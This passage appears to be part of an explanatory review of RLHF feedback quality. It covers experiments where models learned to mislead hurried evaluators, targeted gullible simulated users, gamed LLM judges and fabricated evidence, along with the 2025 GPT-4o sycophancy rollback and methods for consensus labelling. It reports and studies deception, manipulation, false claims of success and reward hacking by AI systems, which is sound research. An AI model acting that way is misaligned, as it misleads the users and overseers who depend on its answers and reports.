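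As a control, Wen and colleagues rewarded the models for actual correctness. Correctness then improved, and approval of wrong answers rose much less than with the imperfect rewards.

The hurried evaluators judged only the finished models and supplied none of the training labels. The experiment therefore tests whether tricks that models learn from an imperfect reward also fool people in a hurry.

### Bugs in the experiment

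In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026) examined the experiment's code and found that important text was missing during training. They had planned to build on the experiment, but noticed that their trained models gave the same letter, either A or B, about 98% of the time.

| Set-up | Problem with the reward | Problem with the policy's input | Rerun with fixes? |
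|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, task-specific reward | The reward model never received the passage, either in its own training or in the policy's | The passage was cut to its opening, too little to settle the answer in 86–88% of cases | No |
| Questions, general reward | The reward model did not receive the passage while scoring the policy | Same as above | Yes, but without human evaluators |
| Programs | Programs could be at most 384 tokens long, which may have encouraged dense code | About 30–35% of the problem descriptions were cut off | No |

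The policy received at most 482 tokens of text, about a tenth of the average passage. The 86–88% figure comes from GPT-4o, which compared the full and shortened passages.

These faults directly affect the question-answering results. Without the passage, a reward model can score how plausible an argument sounds but has little information about whether the answer is right. In the formula above, *t* and *f* are then nearly equal for equally well-argued answers, so the policy gains almost no reward from being correct. The policy also usually lacked the information it needed to answer correctly. With the general reward, its accuracy on questions with two options was about 52% before training and 50% afterwards, which is what guessing would produce.

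The programming result is less open to this criticism, because most problem descriptions were complete and passing two tests is some evidence that a program works. Chandna and colleagues suspect that the length limits contributed to the unreadable code, but would be somewhat surprised if the limits explained most of the effect.

### What the corrected run found

For the rerun, Chandna and colleagues used Llama 3.1 8B, which can take in much longer texts than the original Llama 2. They gave the full passage to both the policy and the reward model, and had the policy reason before choosing an answer. Accuracy now rose from 49% to 72% as the reward increased. (An appendix gives 36% to 70%, but the improvement is large either way.)

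In a second run, they kept the new model and prompts but removed the text again. Accuracy stayed close to chance but no longer fell as the reward rose. Changing the model or prompts must therefore have been enough to stop the decline, which undercuts their claim that the missing text was entirely responsible for the reward hacking. They didn't test the two changes separately, partly because each full run used eight high-end processors for about three days.

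The second run also doesn't refute the original claim that approval rises without a matching rise in correctness. A model whose reward rises while its accuracy stays near chance would fit that claim.

Chandna and colleagues did not repeat the human evaluation either. Their corrected model still got 28% of questions wrong, and nobody has tested whether those wrong answers had become more convincing. The rerun does show that RLHF with a general reward model can make this kind of model much more accurate when the relevant text is available.

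### The reply and what remains of the result

Wen and colleagues replied that the flaws in the reward models were deliberate. They argued that withholding the passage imitates people in a hurry, who can't check a long article. They added that popular training software often shortens texts, and that many companies can't afford to train on long ones. They maintain that the deception was unintended because they never prompted the models to deceive or rewarded deception directly, but they accept that people may disagree about what counts as unintended.

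The argument about hurried evaluators is partly convincing. Chandna and colleagues' reward model received the whole passage, with the genuine quotations marked, so it had more information than someone with three minutes. But the original reward model had less information than the evaluators, who could search the passage for a quotation. A realistic substitute for the evaluators would have more information than the original reward model and less than Chandna and colleagues'.

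The reply is less convincing about the policy. An evaluator's lack of time doesn't justify hiding most of the passage from the model that has to answer the question. The original paper also presented its method as a standard RLHF pipeline and didn't mention the shortened passages. An appendix table does list the reward models' inputs without the passage, so an attentive reader could have noticed that omission.

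The question-answering results therefore support a narrower claim, that training for approval can produce persuasive guesses when neither the model nor its judge has enough information. The programming result is still suggestive evidence for the broader claim, but the experiment needs to be rerun with complete problem descriptions. Chandna and colleagues agree that optimizing for human feedback clearly creates an incentive to mislead people, and they write that this has already happened in products trained on user feedback.

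### Users who are easily swayed

*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) describes an experiment in which language models played the users and rated a chatbot's replies from 1 to 10. Each round of training made the chatbot more likely to reply as it had in the best-rated sixteenth of conversations and less likely to reply as it had in the worst-rated sixteenth. These two groups stood in for conversations that users had marked with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down.

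The first experiments used simulated users who all rewarded bad behaviour. Llama-3-8B-Instruct was almost entirely harmless at first, but within a few rounds of training it learned to encourage drug use and theft, agree with extreme political views, and claim that failed bookings had succeeded. Google's Gemma 2 models, with up to 27 billion parameters, learned similar behaviour.

Not all real users would reward such replies, so Williams and colleagues made only some users in the therapy conversations easy to sway. The chatbot received a short profile of each user, which hinted at whether the person was gullible or independent. Even when just 2% of users were easily swayed, the chatbot learned to encourage their harmful wishes while advising everyone else properly.

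Such a small group can matter because training used only the examples with the most extreme ratings. If the 2% gave the highest ratings, they would supply almost a third of the examples in the top sixteenth.

The chatbot also has to recognise these users. If a harmful reply gains as many rating points with an easily swayed user as it loses with anyone else, a chatbot that can't tell them apart benefits from harmful replies only when more than half of all users are easily swayed. Williams and colleagues tested subtler cues with an even mix of the two groups, and a preference for red or blue was enough for the chatbot to tell them apart. When the opening messages were identical, the chatbot had to work out the difference during the conversation. It behaved harmfully in 75% of conversations with easily swayed users and 20% of those with others. Because the groups were equal in size, these tests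 don't show that a chatbot could pick out a 2% minority without a revealing profile.

The harm was also hard to detect and prevent. The trained models often scored no worse than before on standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity. Mixing in Anthropic's HH-RLHF data hardly reduced the harmful behaviour in the therapy conversations, even when it made up 75% of the training data. Removing conversations that an LLM judge considered harmful helped in some cases, but the booking assistant then learned to talk users out of booking instead of lying to them.

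Williams and colleagues simulated their users, and parts of the simulation were artificial. For example, the booking tool always failed, and users who took harmful advice were scripted to have a good experience. The experiment shows that targeted manipulation can emerge, but not how often it would. Williams and colleagues cited Wen and colleagues' human study as support from real people, but Carroll's later critique weakens that support.

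Paid annotators are harder to target because the model usually has no information about who will judge its answer, so it can learn only tricks that work on annotators in general. HH-RLHF is an exception because the annotators' own messages could reveal something about them.

### Evaluators who judge too early

Even a careful evaluator can lack information. *RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) simulated shoppers who asked a chatbot for advice about products such as televisions. The chatbot had a full list of each product's features, which the shoppers couldn't see. A larger language model played the shoppers and compared conversations either straight after the advice or after learning something about how the purchase had turned out.

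The researchers scored how well the advice served the shopper. A purchase that lacked the required feature scored −1, no purchase scored 0, and a suitable purchase scored the lowest available price divided by the price paid. When ratings came straight after the advice, satisfaction rose during training while the average score fell below zero. One model falsely claimed that two televisions had the 8K resolution a customer wanted. When ratings came after the outcome, satisfaction and the score rose together, and the model said that no option had 8K.

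This comparison is informative because the two versions differed mainly in what the evaluator knew. In a later online study, the model trained on delayed ratings led people to make better choices and be more satisfied. They tested finished models, though, and the training feedback was simulated.

*Machine Bullshit* (2025) reports a similar pattern. After RLHF, the share of answers with a top satisfaction rating rose by 48% to more than 80%. In a shopping test, all four measured kinds of misleading language also became more common after RLHF. On political questions, weasel words increased the most, by about 9.8%.

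### A judge with all the information it needs

In *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, Wang (2026) trained small models on school maths problems and rewarded them when an LLM judge considered a solution correct. The judge didn't receive the answer key, but it did receive the problem and the solution, which is enough to check the arithmetic, so missing information can't explain the results.

| Source of reward | Policy's parameters | Accuracy on new problems | Answers the judge accepted |
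|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 1.5 billion | 61% to 61% | 66% to 78% |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 1.5 billion | 61% to 59% | 69% to 90% |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 1.5 billion | 61% to 43% | 78% to 99% |
| OLMo 2 1B | 0.5 billion | 33% to 2% | 62% to 100% |
| Answer key | 1.5 billion | 61% to 65% | not applicable |

The 7-billion-parameter judge accepted one solution in which every step was right except the last, which added 5, 8 and 28 and got 31. Within a model family, larger judges accepted fewer wrong answers by the end of training, but none produced a clear gain in accuracy.

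Using the answer key as the reward raised the larger policy's accuracy by 5.4 points in a test on 500 problems, so that policy could have improved with a better reward than the judges gave. The smaller policy made no detectable gain even with the answer key, so its failure to improve under the judges isn't evidence against them, though its fall to 2% is. The judges are weak by current standards, and Wang trained without a KL penalty.

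Making evaluators more sceptical may not stop models from misleading them. In *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization* (2026), a model played a prosecutor and earned reward only for moving a juror towards conviction. Training made it use more misleading strategies, including fabricated evidence, especially when the juror was hard to persuade. But the model's task was to persuade, so the result is weak evidence about models asked to answer accurately.

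### How strong the evidence is

There is now fairly strong evidence that training on simulated evaluators can raise approval while accuracy or usefulness stalls or falls. Experiments with different tasks and training methods found this pattern. Wang found that a better-informed reward improved the outcome, as did Liang and colleagues. The size of the effect is much less certain, because these experiments used small models and most were designed around situations in which a failure was likely.

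The evidence about real people is weaker. The main human study has serious faults in two of its three set-ups, and the third has not been rerun. None of these experiments trained one policy on hurried people's labels and another on careful people's labels for the same answers, then had new evaluators judge both policies. That comparison would show how much of the harm comes from haste, and how much would remain with careful annotators who don't know enough to spot errors.

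## A deployed case: user ratings and the April 2025 ChatGPT update

In April 2025, when about 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, OpenAI updated its default model, GPT-4o. It withdrew the update within days because the updated model flattered users too much. The update had added a training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. This is the best-documented case in which cheap feedback seems to have made a widely used product worse.

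Most of what is known comes from two OpenAI posts, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* (29 April 2025) and the more detailed *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2 May 2025). The New York Times later interviewed more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees for Hill and Valentino-DeVries's investigation, *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (2025).

OpenAI released the update over 24 and 25 April, and users soon complained. ChatGPT had praised some of them after they said they had harmed animals or stopped taking their medication, according to Live Science's *'Annoying' version of ChatGPT pulled after chatbot wouldn't stop flattering users*. When one user mockingly proposed a "soggy cereal cafe", ChatGPT replied that the idea "has potential". OpenAI wrote that the model had also validated doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions.

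By Sunday OpenAI had decided the update was a failure. Late that night it tried to reduce the flattery by changing the system prompt, the standing instructions the model receives with each conversation. On Monday 28 April it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

### A reward from users' clicks

OpenAI combines several rewards during reinforcement learning, for qualities such as correctness, helpfulness, safety and whether users like the answer. The April update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, changed ChatGPT's memory and incorporated more recent data. OpenAI believes these changes together weakened its "primary reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check".

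Each change had looked beneficial when OpenAI tested it separately, but such changes can still fail in combination. Suppose a flattering answer's total reward is 0.7 points below a frank one's, and each of three changes raises the flattering answer's score by 0.3. With any one change, the frank answer still leads by 0.4 points, and training with a penalty weight of 0.1 would divide the odds of flattery by about 55. With all three, the flattering answer leads by 0.2 points, and the same training would multiply those odds by about seven.

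### How much the clicks explain

OpenAI called its explanation an "early assessment" and wrote that user feedback had "likely" amplified the shift. Hill and Valentino-DeVries give a more definite account, in which OpenAI's teams found that training had put too much weight on exchanges that users liked. OpenAI could help settle the matter by training the same update without the thumbs reward and comparing the two models, but it has published no such ablation.

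The model was probably too flattering before April. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote in a post quoted by 9to5Mac that "the last couple of GPT-4o updates" had made it "too sycophant-y and annoying", which would include the March version that OpenAI went back to. In its first post, OpenAI described thumbs ratings as a normal part of how it teaches its models. It may have used them in some other way before April, so it is unclear how much the new reward added.

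OpenAI didn't say what its primary reward signal was, either, so the case is weak evidence that labels from paid annotators would have kept the model honest. The newspaper's reporting adds detail, but its account of internal events also comes from OpenAI's staff, some of them anonymous.

It is also hard to say how much harm this update did. Hill and Valentino-DeVries found nearly 50 cases of people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT, but these cases can't simply be attributed to a version that was available for less than a week.

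### Why the release tests didn't stop it

OpenAI ran several kinds of checks before the release.

| Check | What it covered | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Offline evaluations | Maths, coding, chat performance, personality and general usefulness | Generally good |
| Safety evaluations | Mainly misuse, plus answers on high-stakes topics such as suicide | Among the best-scoring candidates |
| Hands-on testing by experts | How the model feels in use | Some testers felt it was slightly off |
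| A/B tests | Thumbs ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage | Users liked it |

None of these checks measured sycophancy directly, although OpenAI's published guidelines for model behaviour discouraged it. Its competitor Anthropic developed a test for sycophancy in 2022.

In an A/B test, a company gives some users the new version and compares their reactions with those of users who still have the old one. This can give good evidence about which version people prefer. But OpenAI used thumbs ratings both as part of this model's training reward and as one of the measures in the test, so it couldn't use the test to tell better answers from more flattering ones.

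Four employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that the A/B testers were also more likely to come back to this version every day. Return visits are a different measure from clicks, but flattery could plausibly increase both. The public complaints came from OpenAI's "most vocal users", so they don't prove that most people disliked the update.

OpenAI's Model Behavior team, which is responsible for ChatGPT's tone, judged the new version without relying on users' approval and thought it was too eager to validate users and keep them talking. Accounts differ on how clear the team's warning was. OpenAI wrote that its hands-on testing hadn't explicitly flagged sycophancy, but three employees said the team had created a Slack channel to discuss it. Perhaps that discussion never became part of the formal review. OpenAI decided to launch because of the positive signals from users, and later described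 the decision as "the wrong call".

### What a click records

Unlike paid annotators, who judge the answers they are assigned, users choose whether to rate an answer, and few do. Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) report in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* that only about 0.1% of messages from Meta's chatbot receive a "Love" reaction, a heart that users can attach to an answer. These reactions are most common in emotional conversations and often come at the end of a chat. A reward model trained on them therefore learns mostly from a few kinds of user and situation.

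Users also usually rate one answer without seeing an alternative. Han and colleagues tested how much this matters by keeping only one answer, labelled as accepted or rejected, from each pair in Anthropic's helpfulness data. A reward model trained on these single answers was only about 3% less accurate at predicting preferences than one trained on full pairs. But the labels came from annotators who had seen both answers, so the test doesn't cover the effects of users choosing what to rate.

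Users rate answers to their own prompts, with no labelling instructions and little reason to check facts before clicking. Han and colleagues found that users did give Love reactions to factual answers that seemed correct, but their reward model was poor at distinguishing factual answers from non-factual ones.

Frik, Bernd and colleagues (2026), in *Designing the Future of User Feedback for Generative AI*, reviewed feedback tools in 32 AI products and reported that many were hard to find or used unclear terms. They still see user feedback as cheap and potentially more representative than feedback from trained annotators. Users have the advantage of knowing what they wanted from an answer, which an annotator often has to guess.

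### Meta's tests with real users

Han and colleagues' main experiment comes closest to the ablation that OpenAI didn't publish. They trained three versions of a 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 model that differed only in the weight on a reward model that predicted Love reactions. The weights for helpfulness and safety stayed at 0.7 and 0.3. They then tested each version on real users, with at least a million prompts per version.

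| Weight on Love reward | Change in Love reactions | Helpfulness score | Safety violations | Messages containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Baseline | 1.53 | 11.4% | 0.72% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | 1.46 | 12.8% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | 1.28 | 12.7% | 2.8% |

The trained models became more cheerful and asked about half as many follow-up questions. They also said goodbye more often, because messages with "bye" in the training data were twice as likely to receive a Love reaction. The most heavily trained version would have won an A/B test judged only by Love reactions, even though it sometimes repeated its farewell turn after turn while the user typed gibberish.

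Han and colleagues describe the drop in helpfulness as 4% to 16%, but percentages mean little for scores with no natural zero. If the scores are accurate, a drop of 0.25 points is a moderate loss, because under the Bradley–Terry model people would prefer the baseline's answer about 56% of the time. The experiment shows that rewarding clicks can change a deployed model's style with some loss of quality, but it doesn't reproduce the ChatGPT failure because Han and colleagues did not test whether the models agreed with false beliefs.

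The clicks do contain useful information. New users who gave more Love reactions on their first day were more likely to be active a week later. Across ten earlier model versions, the reward model's average score had a correlation of 0.95 with the actual change in Love reactions. The reward model therefore predicts clicks well, but it may not predict whether an answer is true or helpful.

A later Meta project decided against using such rewards directly. Nie, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *CharacterFlywheel*, describe how they trained the AI characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. Their models for predicting thumbs-up reactions broadly agreed with a reward model trained on annotators' preferences, but they found several biases that reinforcement learning could exploit:

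- Users often skipped rating a clarifying question and rated the final answer, so the models favoured long answers over questions.
- Users tended to click at the end of a conversation, where thanks and flattery are common. Nie and colleagues link this to the ChatGPT case.
- The share of positive ratings varied by type of conversation, so a model could predict ratings by recognising, say, romantic role-play instead of judging the answer.
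- The models also paid too much attention to how satisfied the user had seemed earlier in the conversation.

They give no figures for the size of these biases. They kept the click predictors only as an extra score for selecting examples for the model to imitate, which limits how far the model can exploit them.

Their A/B tests did find one over-optimized version. A reward model scored its answers higher than its predecessor's on 70.7% of prompts from user traffic, but a measure of active users' engagement fell by 2.9%. The test worked because it measured engagement instead of the reward, which came mainly from trained annotators. It would not have caught flattery that made people chat more.

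### Approval of answers that mislead

Ratings from users of Anthropic's chatbot, Claude, suggest that the problem isn't limited to ChatGPT. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) used an AI classifier on more than 500,000 rated interactions from late 2024 to late 2025. They looked for conversations that could distort a user's beliefs, conversations in which the user left moral judgements to Claude, and conversations in which the user left personal decisions to it. All three kinds received a higher share of thumbs-up ratings than average.

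Approval was also above average when users appeared to have adopted a false belief because of the conversation. It was well below average when they had acted on Claude's advice or judgement in ways that conflicted with their own values, probably because many of these users had expressed regret. Users can click thumbs-down for a harm they notice, but someone who still believes a false claim has no reason to. The evidence is only correlational, since users chose what to rate and nobody knows how they would have rated a different answer.

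A reward model can avoid some of this bias. The researchers wrote 360 artificial prompts designed to elicit such behaviour from Claude, and had a standard Anthropic preference model pick the best of up to 32 answers. The share of harmful answers changed little. Anthropic had trained that preference model for helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness, so the result is consistent with OpenAI's view that other rewards can limit a bias in users' clicks. However, the AI grader was inconsistent, and a neutral reward wouldn't correct a model that already flatters people.

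Praise typed into a chat has similar problems. Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, studied two public collections of conversations and found that prompts followed by praise were slightly more toxic than random ones. Users often praised a model for complying with an improper request. The researchers therefore turned to complaints and had a stronger model rewrite the answer to address what the user disliked. Training on the rewritten answers improved results on MT-Bench's short questions but not on WildBench's longer, more complex ones.

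### What OpenAI says it changed

After the rollback, OpenAI said it would add sycophancy tests to its release process and treat problems such as deception, unreliability and personality as possible reasons to block a launch, even when A/B results look good. It also promised to give more weight to hands-on testing and, in some cases, to let volunteers try a model before release. The sycophancy tests address the failure most directly, because a model can fail them for flattery that users like.

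OpenAI also said it would revise how it uses feedback to give more weight to long-term satisfaction. In August 2025 it wrote that it had "changed how we use feedback" and was improving how it measures usefulness over time. In its two posts about the incident, OpenAI didn't say whether it had removed the thumbs reward or only reduced its weight.

Waiting longer before asking for a rating can help when users find out whether the advice worked, as in Liang and colleagues' simulated shopping experiment, but it helps less when they never discover the error. In the Claude data, most users who had acted on distorted beliefs continued to hold them.

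A company that makes its model less flattering may lose some users' approval. When OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with the less validating GPT-5 in August 2025, many users complained that the new model lacked the old one's personality, and OpenAI soon restored GPT-4o for paying customers, according to *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (2026). Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that in October the head of ChatGPT told staff that the safer version wasn't connecting with users, and linked to a memo that set a goal of increasing daily users by 5% by the end of the year.

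## Trials of better labels: consensus, expert review and AI judges

A developer who doubts a label can ask more people about the same pair and take a majority vote. How much this helps depends on whether annotators make the same mistakes. Suppose each of *n* annotators (an odd number) picks the worse answer with probability *e*, independently of the others. The chance that the majority picks it too is

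$$\sum_{k=(n+1)/2}^{n} \binom{n}{k}\, e^{k}(1-e)^{n-k}$$

where *k* is the number of wrong votes. If *e* is 30%, a three-person vote is wrong 22% of the time and a five-person vote 16%. But if 60% of the people a developer could hire would make the same mistake on a pair, three votes get it wrong 65% of the time and five votes 68%.

Most datasets probably mix the two situations. Suppose annotators err 20% of the time on four-fifths of the pairs and 70% of the time on the rest, which contain something misleading, such as a confident false claim.

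| Labels per pair | Wrong labels overall | Share of the wrong labels that fall on trap pairs |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | 47% |
| 3 | 24% | 65% |
| 5 | 21% | 78% |

Voting among annotators removes random errors and makes the errors they share slightly worse. The resulting dataset has fewer mistakes, but most of the remaining ones favour confident false claims.

### How Nvidia made consensus labels

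For HelpSteer2, Wang and colleagues at Nvidia sent each answer to three annotators. If their helpfulness scores differed by more than two points on a 0 to 4 scale, two more people scored the answer. Answers had 3.41 annotators on average, which suggests that about a fifth needed the extra scores. Each annotator scored both answers to a prompt in succession, to keep the scores comparable and discourage careless scoring. The team also left out non-English prompts and tried to remove those containing code, because they didn't expect these annotators to judge them well.

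When an answer had five scores, Nvidia kept the three closest together. If the scores were 1, 1, 3, 4 and 4, for example, this rule would keep the last three and discard the scores from the two people who thought the answer was poor. The rule can also make careless work look consistent, because any five scores on a five-point scale include three within two points of each other, even if all five people clicked at random.

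The follow-up dataset, HelpSteer2-Preference, used stricter rules than a majority vote. Three to five annotators compared the two answers on a scale from "much better" to "slightly better" in either direction, with no option for a tie. Wang and colleagues averaged the three closest verdicts, rounded the result and dropped the pair if it came to zero, as it did when two people slightly preferred one answer and the third slightly preferred the other. This removed 22% of the pairs. They removed another 10% of tasks because even the closest verdicts were too far apart. The final dataset has 7,118 pairs, a third fewer than HelpSteer2.

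It is unclear how much these steps improved the reward models trained on the data. Scale AI had at least two people review every annotation in HelpSteer2, but it did the same for the older dataset, according to *HelpSteer* (2023). Review alone therefore can't explain why HelpSteer2 produced a much better reward model.

*The Impact of Preference Agreement in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023), a Google study of summarisation, also provides evidence against keeping only the clearest pairs. It compared reward models trained on pairs with different levels of annotator agreement and found that they were more accurate when the training pairs covered a range of agreement. This is probably because unanimous pairs mostly contain obvious differences, so a reward model trained only on them has few subtle ones to learn from.

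### What a single winner leaves out

Consensus labelling assumes that each prompt has one best answer. Chua and colleagues questioned this assumption in Malaysia, where the year of independence can defensibly be given as 1957, when Malaya became independent, or 1963, when Malaysia was formed. They took topics from Malaysian online discussions, had language models write three answers to each prompt, and asked 20 participants which answers were acceptable.

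On most prompts, at least two answers had majority support. The third answer in the list won on only 14 of 107 prompts, but a majority accepted it on 73, so picking one winner per prompt made it look unpopular. In one case, about the use of Malay in a private company, the winning answer gave practical advice, while the discarded third answer, which a majority also accepted, explained the tension between national identity and business habits.

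The numbers are weaker evidence of hidden agreement than they seem. Participants accepted 65% of all the answers they saw. If each had accepted answers at random at that rate, two or more answers would have had majority support on 80% of prompts, almost exactly the 79% that Chua and colleagues found. The top answers were tied on 41% of prompts, so the winner depended on an arbitrary rule. The study shows that people often find several answers good enough, which a forced choice conceals. Chua and colleagues didn't train a model, so the study can't show whether this affects a chatbot's behaviour.

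For *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs in Safety* (2025), Ali, Zhao and colleagues recruited 1,095 people in the US and Germany to rate a chatbot's answers to prompts about gender, many of them offensive. Each of the 1,761 answers had about three raters, who disagreed on its toxicity score roughly 85% of the time. The researchers combined the scores in five ways and used each version to train seven models, with 1 to 14 billion parameters, using DPO. OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini then scored the toxicity of the trained models' answers from 0 to 1.

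| How the ratings were combined | Change in toxicity score |
|---|---|
| Keep every rating | −0.242 |
| Average the ratings | −0.229 |
| Take the most common rating | −0.158 |
| Keep one person's rating | −0.146 |
| Keep only unanimous answers | −0.039 |

Ali and colleagues conclude that disagreement carries useful information and that majority voting suppresses minority views. A simpler explanation for part of the pattern is the amount of training data. Only about 15% of answers had unanimous ratings, so the method that required unanimity left roughly 260 answers to train on, while the method that kept every rating used all 5,475.

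Averaging beat the majority vote even though both gave one rating per answer, so the amount of data doesn't explain the difference. With three raters and five possible scores, often no score occurs twice, and the researchers then picked one at random. This may be why majority voting did hardly better than using one person's rating. Averaging also hides who disagreed, yet it did almost as well as keeping every rating. The experiment is therefore better evidence for keeping the strength of people's judgements than for preserving minority views.

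Two other results fit this reading. Reducing the five-point scale to two points lowered the improvement from 0.242 to 0.198, though it also meant leaving out neutral ratings. When Wang and colleagues gave "much better" labels three times the weight of "slightly better" ones, their reward model's accuracy on RewardBench rose from 91.5% to 92.7%.

In Ali and colleagues' experiment, the method of combining ratings also mattered more than who gave them. Models trained on women's ratings were only 0.035 less toxic than models trained on men's. Keeping every rating instead of only the most common one made a difference of 0.084.

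### Estimating who is reliable

*Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback* uses Dawid and Skene's method of estimating annotators' reliability to decide how much each vote on a preference pair should count. Annotators can vote for the first answer, the second answer or a tie. Each annotator has a table of probabilities that shows how likely that person is to cast each vote, given each possible true verdict. The table can therefore describe someone who calls too many ties as well as someone who is often wrong.

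The true verdicts are unknown, so the algorithm alternates between two steps. It first uses the current tables to calculate how likely each verdict is for each pair:

$$P(t \mid \text{votes}) \;\propto\; \pi_t \prod_{j} C^{(j)}_{t,\,y_j}$$

Here π<sub>t</sub> is how common verdict *t* is overall, and *y*<sub>j</sub> is annotator *j*'s vote. The method then updates each annotator's table by comparing their votes with these likely verdicts, and repeats both steps until the estimates barely change.

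Suppose one annotator is right 90% of the time and picks answer A, while two others are each right 60% of the time and pick B. The first vote favours A by 9 to 1, and the other two together favour B by 2.25 to 1. The combined odds are 4 to 1 for A, although B has the majority.

The second part of the method reduces the influence of disputed pairs in DPO. It multiplies each pair's loss by

$$w = \frac{1}{2}\left(\tanh\frac{1-H}{\lambda} + 1\right)$$

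where *H* measures how evenly the votes divide, after weighting them by reliability and leaving out ties. *H* is 0 for a unanimous vote and 1 for an even split. With λ set to 1, the weight is 0.88 for a unanimous pair and about 0.51 for a three-to-two vote among equally reliable people, so disputed pairs still count for more than half as much as clear ones.

The researchers trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct on MultiPref with and without each part. AlpacaEval 2 and Arena-Hard are benchmarks on which an LLM judge compares the model's answers with those of an earlier GPT-4 model. The AlpacaEval win rates below are corrected for length.

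| Training method | AlpacaEval 2 win rate | Arena-Hard win rate |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary DPO | 35.6% | 43.7% |
| DPO without the least confident labels | 36.1% | 45.2% |
| Weights for disputed pairs only | 35.8% | 42.5% |
| Reliability estimates only | 37.5% | 45.4% |
| Both parts | 38.3% | 46.6% |

Most of the gain came from estimating reliability. That step also classed 29% of pairs as ties and dropped them, compared with 12% under equal voting, so some of the benefit may come from removing close pairs. Dropping the labels that annotators were least sure about produced about half the improvement on Arena-Hard but little of the improvement on AlpacaEval.

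Across two datasets, two models and three training methods, the full method raised 32 of 36 win rates, and 15 of those increases were statistically significant. But on HelpSteer2, ordinary DPO lowered Llama's uncorrected AlpacaEval win rate from 31.6% to 29.0%, and the new method recovered only half a percentage point.

The algorithm also needs enough votes from each annotator. Most of those it rated least reliable in MultiPref had labelled very few pairs. Like the method that Hosseini and colleagues simulated, it can also treat a majority as reliable when its members share a mistake.

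### Tests, second reviewers and audits

A developer needs a judgement from outside the group to find mistakes that annotators share. In *Safe RLHF*, a project at Peking University, for example, the researchers hired annotators through a local firm and tested about 200 candidates against answer keys they had written themselves. The 70 who reached 90% accuracy got the work and were paid an average of $7 to $9 an hour, at least about twice the local average.

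A team at the firm reviewed every batch of labels. The researchers then checked at least 10% of each batch and accepted it if they agreed with at least 90% of the labels they checked. It took two researchers to reject a batch. The researchers didn't aim for full agreement because it would have cost too much and could have imposed their own biases on the data. The firm's reviewers also collected questions about unclear cases and discussed them with the researchers, sometimes daily.

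An audit like this catches bad batches more reliably than mediocre ones. If auditors check 50 labels in a batch of 500, a batch with 20% of its labels wrong passes 5% of the time, and one with 15% wrong passes 22% of the time. The audit also leaves most individual errors in place, because nobody checks the other 450 labels against the researchers' judgement.

The 90% figure probably overstates how accurate the labels were. If two people each match the researchers' choice on at least 90% of the same pairs, they must match each other on at least 80%, but the crowdworkers agreed with each other only 69% of the time on helpfulness and 67% on safety. Perhaps the researchers approved any choice they found defensible, or the audits included easier judgements. The test would be stricter if auditors labelled each pair before seeing the annotator's choice.

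When the researchers asked annotators for one overall preference instead of separate judgements of helpfulness and safety, their approval rate in audits fell from at least 90% to below 80%. Annotators had to decide for themselves how to weigh helpfulness against safety, and more checking wouldn't have given them a rule for doing so.

Online studies often use cheaper checks. Ali and colleagues removed about a quarter of their recruits for failing attention checks, finishing in under five minutes or giving suspiciously uniform answers. These checks catch people who don't read the task, but not those who read it and share a misconception.

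### Do expert labels train better models?

Experts and crowdworkers sometimes disagree about which response is better, but this doesn't show how much a model would gain from experts' labels. A direct test would train two reward models on the same pairs, one with each group's labels, and compare the policies trained with them. MultiPref contains the data for this, but few such tests seem to have been published.

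In MultiPref, experts and crowdworkers picked opposite winners on 9.2% of the pairs where each group was unanimous. If the experts are always right and the crowdworkers' reversals are random, a rough calculation using Chowdhury and colleagues' bound on the harm from random flips suggests that a developer would need about 1.5 times as many crowd labels to make up for the errors. Experts would then be worth hiring only if they cost less than 1.5 times as much per label, and specialists' hourly rates are often at least twice those of ordinary annotators.

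When crowdworkers consistently make the same mistake, such as preferring a confident wrong answer about a drug dose, an expert is worth far more than the extra pay. It therefore makes sense to use experts mainly on questions that require specialist knowledge. Expertise won't settle questions of taste, such as how long an answer should be.

### More pairs or more labels per pair

A developer who can afford 3,000 labels can label 3,000 different pairs once each or collect several labels per pair for fewer pairs. In Chowdhury and colleagues' bound, the effective number of pairs is *n*(1 − 2*e*)², where *n* is the actual number of pairs and *e* is the error rate of the final labels. The table assumes that each annotator independently errs 30% of the time.

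| Plan for 3,000 labels | Pairs | Wrong labels | *n*(1 − 2*e*)² |
|---|---|---|---|
| One label per pair | 3,000 | 30% | 480 |
| Three labels, majority vote | 1,000 | 22% | 323 |
| Five labels, majority vote | 600 | 16% | 272 |
| Three labels, unanimous pairs only | 370 | 7% | 270 |

By this measure, labelling a new pair is more useful than getting a second label for an existing one, and the dataset with the fewest labelling errors is the least useful. OpenAI's decision to collect mostly single labels for InstructGPT was therefore reasonable if errors were random.

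But each new pair also costs money to prepare, because someone has to write or find a prompt and a model has to answer it. If preparing a pair costs about as much as one label, the first two plans are equally good. If it costs more, collecting three labels per pair is better. A developer can also save money by asking two people first and a third only if they disagree. This always gives the same verdict as a three-person vote but takes 2.42 labels per pair on average instead of 3.

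Repeated labels also show who disagrees and on what, a benefit the formula leaves out. A developer could get much of this information by collecting several labels on perhaps one pair in ten and single labels on the rest. To reduce shared bias, part of the budget should go to people with different knowledge or to time for checking facts.

### AI help for human reviewers

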